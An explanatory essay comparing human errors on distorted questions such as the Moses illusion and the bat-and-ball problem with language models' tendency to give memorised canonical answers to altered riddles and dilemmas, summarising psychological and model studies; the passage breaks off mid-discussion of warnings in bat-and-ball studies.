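# Human errors on altered familiar questions, and what they tell us about similar errors in language models

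## What is an altered familiar question, and why compare people with models on it?

An altered question is a version of a well-known question, riddle or dilemma in which a small change makes the well-known answer wrong or unnecessary. The canonical answer is the answer to the original version. Researchers have recently put many altered questions to language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, and the models often give the canonical answer anyway. Psychologists had already found a similar-looking failure in people, who will answer a question without noticing that it contains a mistake or is harder than it seems. Researchers disagree about whether the similarity is more than superficial.

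A standard example from psychology is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" People readily answer "two", even when they know the Ark was Noah's.

The example most often used to criticize language models is a riddle from the 1970s. A father and son are in a car crash, the father dies, and the surgeon who is about to operate on the boy refuses because the boy is the surgeon's own son. The standard answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2025, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, rewrote the riddle to state that the surgeon was the boy's father, which leaves nothing to solve. Some models still answered that the surgeon must be his mother. A user of Mistral AI's assistant Le Chat made public a conversation about an "emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father", in which Le Chat also answered that the surgeon is the mother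 and added a remark about gender bias. A single chat proves only that the error can happen, but it illustrates how blatant the error can be.

### Language models and famous questions

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a passage, computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, adds one of the likely tokens, and repeats with the longer passage. Developers train the model by running it over a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts that text well. They then train it further to act as an assistant that responds to requests.

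A famous riddle appears on many web pages, usually followed closely by the same answer, so training repeatedly pushes a model towards producing that answer after that text. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested how much nine models had memorised by giving them the first 40% of each of 30 popular riddles and asking for the rest word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost verbatim, which is very hard to do without having stored the text. The models that recalled more riddles also solved more of them (a rank correlation of 0.88), but this is weaker evidence because there were only nine models and the more capable ones may be better at both.

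Many models now have a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, explain why this can help. A model produces each word in one pass through its network, with no built-in way to stop and reconsider. But each pass takes in all the text so far, including the model's own words, so the model can use the written steps like a notepad.

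Reasoning mode does not reliably prevent a model from giving the canonical answer to an altered question. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on classic probability paradoxes disguised in new wording, and the models not reasoning step by step did worst. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) gives an example of the opposite, based on a textbook puzzle about a breeding pair of rabbits whose numbers grow along the Fibonacci sequence (each term is the sum of the two before it). In the altered version, the pair is permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. A model without reasoning mode gave that answer. A model with reasoning mode dismissed the literal reading as "trivial", assumed the rabbits were only temporarily infertile, and returned to the Fibonacci sequence. This single example doesn't show how often reasoning leads to such errors,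 but it does show that answering too quickly can't explain all of them.

### Fast and deliberate thinking

That simple story comes from psychology. Many psychologists distinguish fast thinking (System 1), which is automatic, takes little effort and relies on mental shortcuts, from deliberate thinking (System 2), which is slow, takes effort and is usually more accurate. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized the distinction in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the book that inspired the Mount Sinai study. On this account, someone who answers "two" to the Moses question has given a fast answer without deliberately checking it.

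Hagendorff and colleagues compare next-word prediction in models to fast thinking in people, and written steps to deliberate thinking, but they warn that they do not mean to equate human and machine processes. Their results support this caution, because the ChatGPT models they tested still solved most of the problems when told to give the shortest possible answer and no explanation. *Putting reasons back into reasoning* is more sceptical, and describes models as very able fast thinkers whose apparent deliberation, when properly probed, is more fast thinking. This stretches "fast" to cover a model that has written several pages of working. It is clearer to ask whether a model wrote out steps, and to keep "fast" and "deliberate" for people, whose time and effort psychologists can measure.

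### Three tasks that people run together

Discussions of these errors tend to mix three tasks, which differ in what the text contains and how a good answerer should respond to it.

| Task | Example | State of the text | Correct response | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted question | Moses and the Ark | Contains a false detail | Object to the question | Answer as if it were sound |
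| Unfamiliar problem with a tempting answer | Bat and ball | Sound, and harder than it looks | Work it out | Give the first answer that comes to mind |
| Riddle or dilemma with the trick removed | The surgeon is the boy's father | Sound, and easier than it looks | Take the text literally | Give the canonical answer, or hunt for a trick |

A distorted question is a general-knowledge question with a false detail in it. In one written by Hagendorff and colleagues, the tempting answer is "Antoni Gaudí", but the question gives the wrong location for his church, the Sagrada Família, which is in Barcelona. A respondent who doesn't know where the church is has not overlooked anything, so whenever a model answered "Gaudí", the researchers separately asked it where the church is. If the model failed this knowledge check, they did not count its first answer as a case of the illusion.

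In the bat-and-ball problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The task is to work out the price of the ball. The question contains no false detail. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct price is ($1.10 − $1.00) ÷ 2, or five cents. The problem belongs to the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), a short set of problems that each have a quick, attractive and wrong answer, here called the intuitive error. Another problem of this type is about when a cave is half full of bats, if the colony doubles every day and fills the cave in 60 days. The correct answer is day 59, and the intuitive error is day 30.

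People can get these problems wrong even if they have never seen them before. The phrase "more than" is enough to prompt a subtraction, and "half" a division by two. Hagendorff and colleagues could therefore write 150 new problems on the same patterns, so that a model could not repeat a published solution but would still be tested on wording that invites the error.

A riddle with the trick removed, by contrast, depends on familiarity with the original. In one popular riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The explanation is that Friday is his horse. Fascendini and colleagues changed the last word to "Monday", so the only explanation needed is that Monday comes three days after Friday. A model that brings in the horse is answering the original riddle.

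Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, did the same to 97 logic puzzles and brainteasers. One of the originals starts with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting changes the difference between any two colour counts by zero or three. For all the chameleons to match, two counts must end at zero, so those two must differ by a multiple of three at the start. The differences here are two, two and four, so the answer is no. Malek and colleagues then changed the 13 to 15, which makes the puzzle easy. The answer is now yes, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

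They also tested whether models that failed the easy version were unable to do the reasoning. For 64 of the puzzles, they kept the logic of the easy version but changed the setting, so that the chameleons became supporters of three football clubs who convert whenever they meet. Every model they tested did better with the new setting. This control serves roughly the same purpose as a knowledge check for a distorted question. It shows that the models could often do the reasoning, and that the easy version's resemblance to the famous original was at least part of the reason they failed.

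Moral dilemmas can be altered in the same way. In a standard medical ethics case, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. The Mount Sinai researchers altered the case so that the parents had already consented, and many models still recommended overriding the refusal.

Distrusting the text helps a reader answer the Moses question, while taking it literally helps with the altered surgeon riddle. A reader in the habit of looking for a catch would therefore do better on the Moses question but worse on the one about the cowboy who leaves on Monday, where they would raise a false alarm by reporting a trick in a question that has none.

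Some altered questions fit none of the three descriptions neatly, because they change the answer without making the problem easy. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door that he knows has no prize behind it, and the contestant should switch to the remaining door. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* includes a variant in which the contestant should keep the first door. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) built 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles with two aims that can conflict: to preserve the original reasoning while changing the answer, and to make the question as trivial as possible. When a variant is still hard, a wrong answer may come from recalling the original or from an ordinary mistake in working out the solution. Riddles with the trick removed give clearer evidence of recall, particularly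 when the model can solve the same problem in another setting.

### Why the comparison matters

The best-known human studies use distorted questions and bat-and-ball problems, while the model failures that get attention mostly involve riddles and dilemmas with the trick removed. Models have improved a great deal on the tasks from the human studies. Hagendorff and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT-4 avoided most of the traps in both. Three years later, the nine models that Fascendini and colleagues tested, all without reasoning mode, still correctly answered only about half of the riddles with the trick removed. Someone who claims that models err "like humans" may therefore be comparing a human result on one task with a model result on another.

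The surgeon riddle appears in research on both people and models, which makes it easy to miss that they fail on different versions. People who fail it fail the original, since many of them don't consider that the surgeon could be a woman. Models reliably give the standard answer to the original but get the altered version wrong. The closest human failure is probably the Einstellung effect, in which people keep using a practised method after the problem has changed.

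Familiarity is also hard to match between people and models. Fascendini and colleagues collected 600 answers from people and discarded only eight because the participant already knew the riddle. Their participants were mostly seeing the originals for the first time, while some of the models could recite them.

Researchers disagree about what the similarity between human and model errors shows. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) give broadly the same explanation for errors on the altered surgeon riddle and the Moses illusion, which is that the answerer links the question too quickly to a learned answer. They urge caution about concluding that models cannot reason, since nobody concludes this about people from the Moses illusion, but they offer the parallel only as suggestive. Fascendini and colleagues take a less reassuring view. In their experiment, people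 did better on riddles with the trick removed than on the originals, while models did worse.

Errors matter more when the question is a moral one. A model that recommends overriding parents who have consented may not understand why consent matters, or it may understand but fail to apply that understanding because the case looks so much like one it has seen many times. Philosophers and linguists call this the difference between competence (what a person or system is able to do) and performance (what it does on a particular occasion). Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of a model that miscounts the letter "r" in "strawberry". The model receives the word in chunks and has no direct access to the individual letters, so its mistake reveals little about its ability to reason. The transfusion error has no obvious explanation of this kind, because the parents' consent is stated in plain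 words.

The comparison raises the questions of whether people and models make the same kind of error on these tasks, and what a model's failure on an altered dilemma shows about its moral competence. Answering the first would not settle the second. If the errors are alike, such a lapse is weak evidence that a model lacks moral understanding, just as it would be in a person, but a hospital would still have reason to worry about how often it happens. If they are not alike, human errors do not excuse the model's, which need a separate explanation.

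## Why do people answer a question that contains an error they could spot?

The Moses illusion is the error of answering a distorted question as if it were sound, despite knowing the fact that exposes the mistake. There are several innocent explanations. People may not really know the story behind the question, may misread the name in it, may notice the mistake but be too polite to mention it, or may not try very hard. Psychologists have tested these explanations since 1981, and the illusion persisted in every test, though it was smaller in some.

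### The first experiments

Erickson and Mattson reported the illusion in *From Words to Meaning* (1981). They warned people that some questions might be distorted and have no answer, then asked them general-knowledge questions, four of which contained a false detail. According to *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020), participants answered the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong 52.3% of the time, even though they knew enough to spot the error.

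The warning was specific. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, modelled their instructions on it. They told students to expect some ill-formed questions and gave the example of a question asking why President Gerald Ford was forced to resign. They explained that Ford was not forced to resign, so the right response was "can't say". The students then answered one ordinary question about Switzerland, followed by the Moses question. Of the 17 who read it in normal print, 15 answered "two".

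In their second experiment, Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked whether each was true or false. The error rate fell to 26.5%. The drop seems to come partly from focus, because the new wording puts the false name at the front of the sentence, where it gets more attention. Some of the drop may also come from asking people to judge a sentence rather than find an answer. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002), a doctoral thesis on the illusion, compared questions with statements directly and found that questions produced more errors.

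Brédart and Modolo (1988) ran a cleaner test of focus, in French, using only true-or-false statements. Some statements put the false name in focus ("It was Moses who took two animals of each kind"), and others put another part of the sentence in focus ("It was two animals of each kind that Moses took"). Büttner lists error rates of 9.2% for the first form and 34.1% for the second.

Erickson and Mattson's third experiment varied the false name. People accepted Moses and sometimes other biblical figures such as Adam or Abraham, but the illusion disappeared when the name was Nixon. Later accounts give different error rates for the names people accepted. Speckmann and Unkelbach give 52.3%, which may be a slip because it is exactly the figure from the first experiment. Büttner gives 35.8% for the original false names and lower rates for the others. The Nixon result matters most because it shows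 that people take in the name, understand the instructions and are willing to object.

### Four explanations

*Locus of the Moses Illusion* (Reder and Kusbit, 1991) compares four explanations, which *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) describes as follows. People might notice the error but ignore it to cooperate with the questioner. They might not take in the false name. They might read it correctly but retrieve an incomplete memory of the story. Or they might have both the name and the memory available but compare them only loosely.

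To test the cooperation explanation, Reder and Kusbit gave people one of two instructions. Under the literal instruction, the correct response to the Moses question was "can't say". Under the gist instruction, people had to overlook small errors and answer the question that was obviously intended, so the correct response was "two". People were faster and made fewer errors under the gist instruction. In one of the experiments that Büttner tabulates, they answered 76% of questions correctly under the gist instruction and 57% under the literal one. The cooperation explanation predicts the opposite. If people noticed the error and politely passed over it, the literal task should be easier, because they would only have to report the error, while the gist task adds the step of setting it aside.

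Reder and Kusbit tested whether people miss the error because they barely read the false name. They showed the questions one word at a time and timed each word. If anything, people spent longer on "Moses" when they missed the error than when they caught it, so skimming the name doesn't seem to explain the mistake.

If the retrieval explanation is right, refreshing people's memory should help them spot the error. Reder and Kusbit tested this by having some participants study the relevant facts minutes beforehand (for instance, that Noah took two animals of each kind). Studying made them faster and more accurate overall, but they still missed errors such as "Moses" for "Noah" almost as often. Büttner puts the illusion rate at 31% with study and 35% without.

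That left loose comparison, or partial matching, as the remaining explanation. Speckmann and Unkelbach point out a weakness in the first step of this argument by elimination. Comparing literal and gist instructions assumes that participants remember the instruction and follow it throughout. The gist task may have been easier because it is what people do in ordinary conversation, where they expect the questioner to be cooperative. Speckmann and Unkelbach therefore tested the cooperation explanation in a different way, described below.

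### How partial matching works

In Kamas and colleagues' proposal, memory is a network of linked concepts. Reading a word activates its concept, and the activation spreads to linked concepts. In the Moses question, "animals", "of each kind" and "Ark" all activate the same stored story. Once the story's activation passes a threshold, the reader accepts it as the one the question is about and retrieves the answer, "two". The reader doesn't have to compare the name in the question with the name in the story.

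Moses doesn't prevent this, because he is linked to the story too. He and Noah are both old, bearded biblical figures with famous stories involving water. Nixon has no such links. The network also has limited activation to share among the words of a question, so Nixon uses up some that would otherwise have reached the story. The match is too weak, and the reader looks again. Song and Schwarz quote a later version of the theory that makes this second look explicit: a quick first pass flags possible mismatches, and the reader carefully inspects only the flagged questions.

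If this is right, people should miss the error more often when more of the question's words fit the story. In an earlier study by Reder and Cleeremans (1990), accuracy under the literal instruction was 63% when few terms in the question were associated with the fact and 34% when many were. Büttner reports that the number of associated terms made almost no difference under the gist instruction.

People can miss an error because it fits a scene they expect, as well as because it fits a fact they have stored. Barton and Sanford (1993) asked people where the survivors of a crash should be buried. Everyone knows that survivors are alive, so lack of knowledge can't explain why people missed the error. In the figures that Büttner collected, between 26% and 46% of people noticed the problem when the crash involved a plane, depending on the wording, and between 73% and 93% noticed it when the crash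 involved a bicycle. Burial fits the aftermath of a plane crash better than that of a bicycle accident.

Kamas and colleagues also tested what people match when they read a question. In their last experiment, each test question followed another question that brought out a feature distinguishing the two names ("What sea did Moses part?"), brought out a feature they share ("What religions study the story of Moses?"), or was irrelevant. People fell for the illusion 30% of the time after a distinguishing question and 41% or 42% of the time after the other two kinds. Kamas and colleagues conclude that people match features of concepts rather than whole words, which would explain why drawing attention to "Moses" helps less than drawing attention to what makes Moses different from Noah.

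They also argue that memory could hardly work otherwise. A question seldom uses the words in which a person stored the answer, and a friend's face never looks quite the same twice. As a contrast, they cite S., a man with an extraordinary memory whom the psychologist Alexander Luria studied. S. remembered exactly what he had seen and had trouble recognizing faces because they kept changing. On this view, the Moses illusion is a side effect of a process that usually serves people well.

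### With the correct answer on the screen

Speckmann and Unkelbach ran four experiments with a total of 914 participants. In the first, German students answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted. The choices for the Ark question were "two", "three", "can't say" and "don't know", and the other questions had similar choices. Students were told that some questions might be unanswerable and that "can't say" was the correct answer to those. They could therefore object with one click and without offending anyone, but they still chose "two" or its equivalent for an average of 9.74 of the 20 distorted questions.

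This design had three weaknesses. The options always appeared in the same order, so the students could have learned that the first one was usually right. They might also have taken "can't say" to mean "I don't know". Finally, nobody had checked whether they knew the facts. The second experiment, with 200 Americans recruited online, addressed all three. Half the participants saw the options in shuffled order, which made no reliable difference. The correct option now read "This question can't be answered in this form". At the end, everyone answered open questions such as "Which biblical figure took two animals of each kind on the Ark?"

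Participants passed this knowledge check 73.2% of the time. They gave the erroneous answer to 54% of all distorted questions and to 52% of those for which they later supplied the right name. Not knowing the right name therefore explains very little of the illusion.

The 52% may be an underestimate, because the distorted question can damage the knowledge that the later check is supposed to measure. In an unpublished experiment described by Kamas and colleagues, people who had seen a distorted question gave the false name on the later check 13.8% of the time, compared with 2.7% for people who had seen the undistorted version. A knowledge check at the end therefore excludes some people who knew about Noah at the start.

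In their third and fourth experiments, with about 300 students in each, Speckmann and Unkelbach paid some participants 15 or 30 cents for every correct answer and deducted the same amount for every wrong one, with no penalty for "don't know". Participants could earn at most €12 from their answers, on top of a flat €4. In the third experiment, erroneous answers fell from 9.58 of 20 without stakes to 8.93 with the lower stakes and 8.05 with the higher. In the fourth, they fell from 8.24 to 7.49 at both levels, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers pooled the two experiments, the downward trend was statistically reliable but small. They estimated that they paid about €4 for each error avoided.

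The payments are hard to reconcile with the cooperation explanation. If students noticed errors like "Moses" and still chose answers like "two" out of politeness, they gave up money on more than a third of the distorted questions, even though the correct answer, "can't say", was one of the options. Speckmann and Unkelbach concede that people taking tests tend to avoid options like "none of the above", which "can't say" resembles, but they doubt that this habit is strong enough to explain so many errors.

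### Hits, false alarms and d′

So far the measure has been how often people answer distorted questions as if they were sound. This number can mislead on its own, because anyone can reduce it to zero by objecting to every question. To find out whether people can tell distorted questions from sound ones, we also need to know how often they object to sound ones.

In Speckmann and Unkelbach's first experiment, students chose "can't say" for 7.88 of the 20 distorted questions on average, a hit rate of 39.4%. They also chose it for 2.12 of the 20 sound questions, a false-alarm rate of 10.6%.

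Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse judgements of this kind, combines the two rates into a sensitivity score called d′ ("d-prime"). The theory assumes that every question gives the reader some sense that something is off. The feeling is stronger on average for distorted questions, but the two kinds overlap. The reader objects whenever the feeling passes a personal cut-off. Lowering the cut-off produces more hits and more false alarms together, while d′ measures how far apart the two kinds of question are, wherever the cut-off happens to be. The formula is

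d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the centre. Here z(0.394) is −0.27 and z(0.106) is −1.25, so d′ is −0.27 + 1.25, or 0.98. A score of 0 would mean that the students could not tell the two kinds of question apart. Someone with 84% hits and 16% false alarms would score about 2.

The same calculation can be made for the other experiments. The d′ values below are calculated from the group averages that Speckmann and Unkelbach report, not taken directly from their paper.

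| Participants | Erroneous answers to 20 distorted questions | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, German students | 9.74 | 39.4% | 10.6% | 0.98 |
| Experiment 2, Americans online | 10.52 | 32.3% | 2.3% | 1.54 |
| Experiments 3 and 4, no stakes | 8.92 | 43.8% | 11.1% | 1.06 |
| Experiments 3 and 4, highest stakes | 7.78 | 45.7% | 11.0% | 1.12 |

The Americans in Experiment 2 made more errors than the students in Experiment 1, but they were better at telling distorted questions from sound ones because they almost never objected to a sound one. The clearer wording of the correct option can't fully explain this, because the students in Experiment 4 had the same wording and still objected to about 2.2 of the 20 sound questions. The two groups also answered partly different sets of questions, which may account for some of the gap.

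Payment made people more cautious but not much better at spotting errors. They gave about one fewer erroneous answer with the highest stakes than with no stakes, but their sensitivity to the errors (d′) barely changed. Much of the reduction came from people switching to "don't know", the option that could not lose them money.

These d′ values are rough, because averaging people with different cut-offs usually makes a group look less sensitive than its typical member. Kamas and colleagues computed d′ for each person and found averages between about 1.6 and 3.1. They used different questions and showed the correct answer after every response. Even with that feedback, people kept making the error throughout the session.

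Kamas and colleagues used this method to re-examine several manipulations that had seemed to reduce the illusion. In one experiment, some participants only had to label each question distorted or normal, while others also had to answer it. The label-only group caught 62% of the distorted questions, compared with 40% for the other group. But their false alarm rate was also higher, at 11% compared with 5%, and d′ was practically the same in both groups (1.62 and 1.70). This suggests that participants who only looked for errors were more willing to report one, but no better at telling distorted questions from normal ones.

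In another experiment, the critical name appeared in capital letters, as in "How many animals of each kind did MOSES take on the ark?" The illusion rate fell from 36% to 23%, while false alarms rose from 4% to 9%. One measure of sensitivity improved slightly, but d′ did not. On average across this experiment and a repeat, people still missed the error a quarter of the time when the false name was in capitals. Kamas and colleagues suspect that Brédart and Modolo's earlier French results on focus have the same explanation. That study did not include matching true statements about Noah, so we cannot tell how many of its participants would also have rejected "It was Noah who took two animals."

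A test that gives a language model only distorted questions has the same gap, because a model that objected to every question would get a perfect score.

### What makes the error more or less likely

Similarity of meaning is the factor with the best-supported effect. Van Oostendorp and de Mul (1990) compared false names closely related to the true one, such as Moses in place of Noah, with less closely related names, such as Adam. According to Büttner, people accepted 29% of statements with a closely related name and 16% of those with a less related one.

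Similarity of sound matters too. Shafto and MacKay's *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* (2000) used questions such as one about the famous line Louis Armstrong spoke when he first set foot on the moon. People usually accepted the question, although they knew that Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician. This happened about as often as the Moses illusion, and less often than when a false name resembled the true one in both sound and meaning. Büttner objects that a shared surname is more than a resemblance, because "Armstrong" by itself matches the moon landing perfectly and only the first name is wrong.

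How a question is printed may also affect whether people notice the error. Song and Schwarz printed their questions in either plain black type or a grey, script-like font that was harder to read. They expected the difficult font to make the text feel less familiar, and so make people less likely to trust the first answer that came to mind. In the first experiment, with 32 students, 88% of those with the easy font answered "two" to the Moses question, compared with 53% of those with the difficult font. In the second, with 60 students and a question that named Joshua instead of Jonah as the man inside the whale, the figures were 47% and 23%.

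The difficult font also hurt performance on the question without an error, which asked what country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. In the first experiment, correct answers fell from 88% to 53%, and some students named a different country. The font seems to have made people doubt their first answer, whether or not it was right, rather than read more carefully. The evidence is thin, because each student answered only one distorted question and the rise in "can't say" answers in the second experiment, from 23% to 40%, was not statistically reliable.

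More recent work raises doubt about the idea behind the font experiment, that a superficial obstacle makes people read more deeply. Hsu and Kaiser (2025), in *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, ran three studies in which some distorted questions contained a second error, such as a typo or a missing word. If noticing a flaw makes readers more careful, a typo should help them notice the distortion. The results suggested that the second error instead distracted people from the first, and gave no clear evidence of a shift to deeper processing. A typo differs from a difficult font, though, because it gives readers a specific error to find, and they may stop looking once they have found it.

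Cantor and Marsh (2017), cited by Speckmann and Unkelbach, found that expertise reduces the illusion, whereas Reder and Kusbit found that studying the relevant fact just beforehand hardly helps. Expertise may help more because an expert on the Bible knows many things that are true of Noah and false of Moses, which a freshly read sentence does not provide, but neither study tested this. Kamas and colleagues found that these features helped when a preceding question brought them out.

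Instructions can help when they specify where to direct the effort. Van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans (1997) asked Dutch participants to judge whether questions were accurately phrased. In Büttner's table, the illusion rate was 18.3% with instructions that stressed accuracy and 32.9% with instructions that gave speed and accuracy equal weight. That is a much larger effect than Speckmann and Unkelbach found with a €12 incentive. One difference is that the Dutch participants had only the wording to check, while the German students earned money for correct answers of every kind. But the table has no false-alarm rates for the Dutch study, so some of the improvement may again reflect a greater readiness to object.

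### Does catching the error take deliberate thought?

The fast-and-deliberate account of thinking implies that people avoid the illusion by stopping to check. Some evidence supports it. People fall for the illusion more often when they have to hold something else in mind, and people with a larger working memory notice more of the errors.

Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, ran three experiments to test whether people need to deliberate to catch the error. Participants answered each question twice and rated their confidence. They gave the first answer under time pressure while doing a memory task, which left them little chance to deliberate, and the final answer with no time limit. If catching the error requires deliberation, correct answers should appear only in the second round.

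Some people caught the error in the first round. "This can't be answered" was the first thing that came to mind, so they had no wrong answer to correct. People who missed the error still had some sense of it, since they were less confident in their wrong answers than in their answers to sound questions, even under time pressure. Both effects tended to be stronger when the false word was less closely related to the true one. For example, the error is easier to notice when Noah is replaced with Goliath than with Moses.

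Beucler and colleagues conclude that a distorted question sets off two quick reactions, one towards the familiar answer and one against the question, and that the response depends on which is stronger. This fits reasonably well with partial matching, since a poor match could make people sense that something is wrong without deliberately checking. Reder and Kusbit's reading times give a similar hint, since people, if anything, slowed down at the name they failed to report.

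Lower confidence does not show that people noticed the error and chose to ignore it, as the cooperation explanation claims. Some of the lower confidence may also come from people who were unsure of the facts. Beucler and colleagues did not check whether their participants knew the facts, partly because seeing a distorted question can make a person's later answer to a knowledge check unreliable. Instead, they chose questions whose facts an earlier group had known 83.4% of the time on average.

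The finding weakens such questions as a measure of deliberate thinking, because a person can evidently answer them correctly without stopping to reflect. Some versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test include them to measure such thinking.

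## Why do people answer an easier question than the one asked?

*Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced the Cognitive Reflection Test as three short arithmetic problems, none of them distorted. Frederick called them easy in the sense that people readily understand the solution once someone explains it. Many people still get them wrong, and they tend to do so in the same way.

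| Problem | Intuitive error | Correct answer | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? | 10 cents | 5 cents | The bat then costs $1.05, which is $1.00 more |
| Five machines make five widgets in five minutes. How long do 100 machines need for 100 widgets? | 100 minutes | 5 minutes | Each machine makes one widget in five minutes, however many machines there are |
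| A patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. How long did it take to cover half? | 24 days | 47 days | The patch doubles from half to full on the last day |

To solve bat and ball with algebra, let *b* be the price of the ball in dollars. The bat costs *b* + 1.00, and the two together cost 1.10:

*b* + (*b* + 1.00) = 1.10

2*b* = 0.10

*b* = 0.05

The intuitive answer meets only one of the two conditions. If the ball costs ten cents and the bat a dollar, the total is right, but the difference is only 90 cents. The same thing happens with other prices. For a total *T* and a difference *D*, the intuitive answer is *T* − *D*, which is twice the correct answer, (*T* − *D*) ÷ 2.

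### How many people get them right

Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people in 35 studies, most of them American university students. On average they solved 1.24 of the three problems. A third solved none, and 17% solved all three. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 48% solved all three, compared with 5% at the University of Toledo. Frederick did not report a separate success rate for each problem.

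Later work gives solution rates for the bat and ball problem alone. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, a 2018 essay on the blog Drossbucket, cites a pooled analysis of 118 CRT studies in which 32% of people solved it, though some of them may have seen it before. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024) gave 4,407 people online a version about a drill and a hammer. 26% solved it, 67% made the intuitive error, and the remaining 7% gave other wrong answers.

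Frederick had other evidence that the wrong answer comes to mind first, even for people who end up with the right one. Some participants had crossed out "10 cents" and written "5 cents" next to it, and nobody had done the reverse. He also asked people to guess what percentage of others would solve the problem. Those who had answered 10 cents guessed 92% on average, and those who had answered 5 cents guessed 62%. He concluded that people who solved it had usually noticed the trap, while the others thought the problem was too easy to get wrong.

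### Exchanging one question for another

Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, explain such errors by attribute substitution. People asked to judge one thing judge a related, easier thing instead and give that as their answer, usually without noticing. For example, people asked how likely it is that a man is a librarian may judge how much he resembles a typical librarian. Psychologists have also applied the idea to moral judgements.

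In the bat-and-ball problem, the person replaces "the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball" with "the bat costs $1.00", which leaves a simple subtraction. *Adieu Bias*, a study of French speakers, uses equations to show this substitution in a version where a park holds 140 adults and children, with 100 more adults than children. If *x* is the number of children, the correct equation is 100 + 2*x* = 140, so there are 20 children. People seem to solve 100 + *x* = 140 instead, which treats 100 as the number of adults, and answer 40.

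The prices in the original bat-and-ball problem may encourage people to answer an easier question. Drossbucket quotes Kahneman and Frederick's suggestion that $1.10 splits naturally into a dollar and ten cents, and that ten cents is about the right size for the answer.

Not everyone accepts that answering "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem is substitution. *Precise/not precise (PNP)*, which uses the spread of people's errors to tell calculation from rough judgement, classifies the answer as the result of the wrong calculation. If people were relying on an impression of the price, their answers should vary, but most people who miss the problem give the same number. Andrew Meyer and Frederick came to a similar view in 2023, when they published 59 studies of the problem with more than 73,000 participants. According to the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years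 Later*, one of their experiments suggested that most people reach 10 cents by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10, and people often know how they got there.

The two accounts are closer than they sound. A person can know that they subtracted $1.00 from $1.10 without realizing that the subtraction answers a different question. But the evidence does rule out the idea that the answer comes to mind without any arithmetic, at least for most people. "Substitution" is a fair name for the mismatch between the question and the calculation, as long as we don't take it to explain why people choose that calculation.

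### Doubt without correction

If people substitute an easier question without noticing at all, the real problem should feel just as easy as the one they solve. De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013) tested this in *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity* with a control problem that had the same structure but left out the "more than" phrase. For bat and ball, such a control would state that the two cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1.00. Ten cents is then the correct answer, and readers have no reason to substitute another question.

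People who made the intuitive error on the real problem were less confident in that answer than in their answer to the control, although they had apparently done the same subtraction both times. If they had missed the phrase "more than" entirely, the two problems would have looked alike to them and they should have been equally confident in both answers. De Neys and colleagues concluded that people who substitute an easier question have some sense that their answer is questionable. Beucler and colleagues later found the same pattern with the Moses illusion.

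This and Frederick's finding that people who answered ten cents expected nearly everyone to solve the problem can both hold, because someone can be fairly sure of "10 cents" and still be surer of the answer to the control problem. Frederick compared different people on one problem, while De Neys and colleagues compared the same people's confidence on two. Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, point to a more direct tension. In a study by De Neys's group, people who solved the problem were more confident than people who missed it, whereas Frederick's account might lead one to expect the opposite.

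The safest reading of the drop in average confidence is that some people sense a problem with their answer and give it anyway. They may not know which step to redo, or may not think the doubt is worth checking. The drop doesn't show that everyone felt a conflict, since a minority with strong doubts could produce it, or that anyone knew what was wrong. Some of it may also come from the wording, because "costs $1.00 more than the ball" is harder to read than "costs $1.00".

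### Telling people they are wrong

The usual explanation of the error is that people don't check their answer. Frederick wrote in 2005 that catching the mistake was practically the same as solving the problem, because nearly everyone who did not answer ten cents answered five cents. Checking takes one addition and one subtraction, which almost any adult can do. If this explanation is right, people should do much better when prompted to check.

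Meyer and Frederick first tried warning people, in five studies with 3,219 participants. *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023), a post on an economics blog, reports that in one comparison, 13% of people solved the problem without a warning and 23% solved it when told to be careful because many people miss it. Across wordings and studies, the effect of a warning on the share of people who solved it ranged from a drop of 9 percentage points to a gain of 17.

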